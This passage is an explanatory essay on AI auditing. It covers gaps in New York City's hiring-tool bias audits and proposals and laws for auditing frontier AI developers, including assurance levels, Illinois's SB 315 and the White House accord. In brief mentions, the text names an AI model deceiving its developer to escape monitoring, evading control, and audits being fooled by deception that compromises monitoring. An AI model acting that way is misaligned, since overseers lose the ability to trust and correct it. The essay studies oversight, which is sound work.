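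Even complete data may describe other companies. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records from real hiring. The rules let an employer rely on records pooled from several employers if it contributed its own or has never used the tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Employers set different cut-off scores for the same tool, so a group that does well in the pool may do badly at one company. Gerchick and colleagues found that DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue tools, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, probably included results from the same underlying analyses. The median score causes a similar problem. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, the share of each group in the top half may be a poor guide to who gets an interview.

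Another 16% of reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Some of these audits gave fake applicants scores generated by a random number function in Python. Random scores come out about equal for every group however the tool behaves, so these audits could not detect bias. In other test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

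The audits also contained errors and omissions. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the legal definition because no group can do better than the most selected one. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

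Some of this may not be the auditors' fault. The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had trouble getting the data they needed, as hired auditors had reported in the League's survey. They also worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors choose favourable data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino likewise describe auditors as depending on whatever data the client supplies. They suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random sample of audited systems, running each one to check that the data are genuine. This would make cheating riskier without requiring the city to repeat every audit.

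### Why a missing audit proves little

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report put the share that use applicant tracking software above 98%. Companies for which no audit was found may still be complying with the law, because some of this software does not screen applicants, and the rules cover a screening tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each needs an audit, but one that weighs all three equally does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply, and outsiders cannot see the weights.

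*Auditing the Audits* summarises research by Wright and colleagues, who searched systematically for audits and notices and found 13 of each. They called this "null compliance". Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law or has decided that the law does not apply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports another lawful explanation, that some employers shied away from using the tools.

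A New York employer that dislikes its audit results can give the tool a little less weight, or conclude that it never gave the tool much, and then publish nothing. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the unpublished ones, as with voluntary audits. This weakens Costanza-Chock and colleagues' case for mandatory disclosure, which depends on every company having to publish.

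It is also hard to check whether employers repeat the audit each year. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using their tools, or the researchers may have missed the new reports. Some companies had erased the old report by posting the new one at the same web address.

### Enforcement

A first violation carries a penalty of up to $500, and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a company that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $546,000, but only if the violations were detected.

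Vilda Vera Mayuga, the department's commissioner at the time, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said it had not received many complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

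The lack of complaints turned out to be poor evidence that employers were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the number of calls at 12, which would mean nine did not get through. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it concerned. Costanza-Chock and colleagues had recommended a standard way to report harm, but in New York even a person who knew about the law would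 have struggled to report a violation.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the auditors' independence, the quality of the audits, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Nobody has established how many of the 17 were actual violations. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of published audits in work by Cornell University and the ACLU, so neither count covers employers that published nothing.

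In its response, the department maintained that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and consult the city's technology office, whose expertise it had barely used. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. The fullest account of this response is by Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, the firm that conducted the HireVue audits. DCI stands to gain if employers expect tougher enforcement, but the account gives little reason to expect it. The department still relies on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain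 about a missing audit of a tool that the employer never mentioned.

The department's leadership changed in January 2026, when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office and appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead it. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early actions over hotel fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged illegal fees, including a judgment with more than $2.2 million in penalties against one agency. The article mentions no case under Local Law 144. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, were still warning employers that little enforcement did not mean low risk.

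The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. These resources partly address the shortage that Mayuga described and would let the department look for violations itself. But more money will not fix the problem that employers are free to judge whether Local Law 144 covers them. The Council's most recent law on the subject, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and does not change what Local Law 144 requires of employers.

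## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

A bias audit in New York covers one tool that makes one kind of decision. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude have no single use to audit, since the same model can draft a letter, write software or help someone plan a cyberattack. Some dangers also arise before customers use a model, for instance if someone steals it. Proposals for auditing frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable of these models, therefore cover the company's safety and security practices as well as its products.

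### Auditing a company instead of a tool

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for audits in which outsiders would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Some co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which evaluate AI models or test products, so their employers could gain from more demand for audits.

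Little of this existed at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and those with greater access usually worked under confidential contracts. Companies often updated a system without giving evaluators access to reassess it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels.

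The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security failures, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. Discrimination, the subject of the pymetrics audit and New York's law, is not a separate category, though a biased output could count as unintended behaviour.

An audit can be right about the system it examined and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens:

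- The company audits its flagship product while running a riskier model internally.
- After the audit, it loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe when an agent chains them together.
- The public interface is secure, but the files that contain the model are poorly protected.

Auditors would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of how a company used its computers can expose a training run it never disclosed. Auditors would also choose their own tests instead of checking the company's selection, which would address the complaint that pymetrics had too much say in the question its auditors investigated.

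### Four levels of assurance

How far a reader can trust an audit depends on how much the auditor accepted from the company without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
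| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; computing records; any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring; tampered hardware supplies |
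| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; facilities at short notice; several independent audit teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen |

After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might conclude that they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, check that the company followed its release procedure, and begin limited continuous monitoring. AAL-3 greatly extends that monitoring, and its conclusions lapse when something important changes. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China, even if one party is trying to cheat.

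Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which can catch carelessness but not dishonesty, as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with investment, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

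The plan calls all these auditors third parties, but only AAL-3 requires that their funding come from someone other than the auditee. An auditor paid by the developer at AAL-1 or AAL-2 would be a second-party auditor under the 2022 study's definition. To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, contracts to include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people to observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and the industry. They also say an auditor should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason. The EU's rules for platform audits are more lenient on refused access.

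### What Illinois will require from 2028

The first American law to require audits of frontier developers, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), is less ambitious. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, after it passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It requires audits of companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

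From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Each company must also hire an independent auditor every year.

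Under Illinois's AI safety law, the auditor checks the developer's compliance with one section of the Act, which contains the duties to follow the framework, publish a report on each new model and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

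The audit tests whether a developer follows its own framework, and only indirectly whether its models are safe. For example, a framework might allow a company to release a model if it fails a particular test of knowledge about biological weapons. The auditor would check that the company ran the test and acted on the result, but would not have to ask whether the test was hard enough or run a better one. The ban on misleading statements gives auditors some reason to look further, because a company that calls a dangerous model safe may be breaking the section they are auditing, but the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, which is fair if it means verification of compliance.

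The rules on auditors and their work address several complaints from the 2022 survey:

- **Access.** Auditors may see everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make them work on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The Act mentions materials but does not expressly give auditors a right to test models or interview staff, both of which Brundage and colleagues include even at AAL-1.
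- **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must justify them as far as it can without revealing the secret. The state agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy.
- **Changes.** Auditors must describe material deviations and recommend improvements where they find them, but nothing obliges the developer to adopt the recommendations.
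- **Qualifications.** Auditors need demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. They do not need accreditation.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as employers and vendors may under New York City's law, and it can pick a different one each year.

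Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit and breaking the company's own framework are both violations. Auditors therefore have more legal backing than most of those in the survey did, since a published finding that a developer ignored its framework gives the attorney general grounds to sue. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company covered, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost. Bad publicity probably matters more than the first fine to a company deciding whether to comply.

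### Reporting incidents to the state

California and New York also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three states' laws very similar, except that Illinois requires an outside audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard.

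| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

In Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act's penalties for failing to report apply only to large ones.

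The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many warning signs. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is hurt or killed, or if a catastrophic risk has materialised. An incident without harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues favour the opposite approach, citing aviation, where near misses are often early signs of later failures.

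Outsiders will also learn little from the reports, because they are exempt from freedom of information requests and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting by January 2029. At the federal level, a White House task force told developers in October to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### Audits by promise

Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. It pursued voluntary commitments instead, and on 29 September 2026 it published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. *Trump's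 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as self-regulation.

The companies and the task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, naming SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)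 quotes a report by the news site Semafor that calls the accord nonbinding.

Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards the auditor would check it against. An auditor hired early could help improve those standards, but would then be auditing its own advice.

A company could also meet the December deadline by signing a contract with almost any firm for almost any work. The dated commitments set no minimum level of access, do not require publication of the results, and give auditors no power to require changes. The board committee might act on a finding, but the committee is part of the company. The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because the Illinois Act lets developers comply with a designated federal law or guidance document instead only if it requires substantially equivalent independent audits.

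Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on two of these points by offering to embed outside evaluators in the company and let them publish their findings, subject to redactions. Embedded evaluators could see how staff make decisions instead of reading about it afterwards, and in the 2022 study's survey only outside auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed. The right to publish is most useful if the company can redact dangerous details but not embarrassing findings. Like the accord, the offer is voluntary, and the company keeps the power to stop or change a model.

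Chiodo and Edwards warn that embedding also creates a risk of capture, in which auditors come to serve the interests of the organisation they are supposed to check. An auditor who spends months among a developer's engineers may adopt their view of which risks are serious, and may hope for a job there. Paying the auditor from an outside fund would not remove this risk, because the influence also comes from daily contact. The higher levels in Brundage and colleagues' plan carry the same risk, since an AAL-3 lead auditor stays for years. Their plan gives an oversight body the unredacted reports and lets it inspect the audit itself, which seems a better safeguard than keeping auditors distant and uninformed.

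### Who is qualified to do this?

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected to the Illinois audit, arguing that no recognised standards or certified auditors exist for it. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which they can do only if such standards exist for AI safety. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, concede much of this. They call the standards nascent and say that audits need meaningful ones to check against.

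The bill's supporters draw a different conclusion. State senator Mary Edly-Allen, its sponsor, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that safeguards should be in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Brundage and colleagues point out that the United States made approval of medicines mandatory only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. The delay until 2028 leaves time to train auditors, and few firms would invest in the training without the prospect of customers. NetChoice's point is a good reason to distrust the first reports but a weaker reason to have no audits, especially since the Illinois auditor's main task is to compare a company's conduct with its written promises, which auditors in other fields already know how to do.

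The case for accreditation is stronger here than it was for hiring tools, because readers of a redacted report cannot check the auditor's work. One scheme has appeared since the 2022 study, under the international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. The standard sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify an organisation's AI management system (its policies and processes for handling AI). National accreditation bodies can use it to check whether a certifier is competent and impartial. However, a certifier that is good at reviewing management processes may still be unable to tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

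Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord has the same gap that worried auditors in 2021. It does not define who may assess a developer, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and such rules would favour firms like hers over new competitors. Still, her description of the accord is hard to dispute, since the companies commit only to hiring an external auditor.

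Desai also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance firms are sufficient alone. Evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms know how to examine controls and evidence. She cites a joint product from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, an AI insurance company, which combines an established security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Brundage and colleagues would let lead auditors subcontract to specialists, and would have auditors accredited by tier and speciality. They also want an oversight body, modelled on the US board for financial auditors, that could revoke accreditation. The 2022 study called for evaluating auditors, and this body would do so continuously instead of only when an auditor enters the market.

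### The people affected

Costanza-Chock and colleagues wanted auditors to involve the people a system is most likely to harm. None of the new arrangements gives those people a real part in the audit. In Brundage and colleagues' plan, auditors interview the company's staff, and users figure mainly as readers who need to know whether to trust a product. The dated commitments under the White House accord do not mention the public.

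Illinois will also let anyone report a critical safety incident to the state, outside the audit. But officials must review only the reports that developers send; reviewing those from the public is optional. The Act also gives injured people no right to sue. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties in a single incident, which excludes the harms that individual users are best placed to describe. Someone whose relative became dependent on a chatbot, or harmed himself after talking to one, would have nothing to report under that definition.

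There is a reason to leave the public out of some of this work. A pandemic or large cyberattack could hurt anyone, so there is no particular community to consult, and publishing details of a biological risk could make it worse. That argument does not apply to emotional dependence or self-harm, where the people affected are identifiable and often know things that are not in the developer's logs. Brundage and colleagues include these harms in the scope of an audit, and an auditor who assessed them without speaking to users would rely largely on the company's account.
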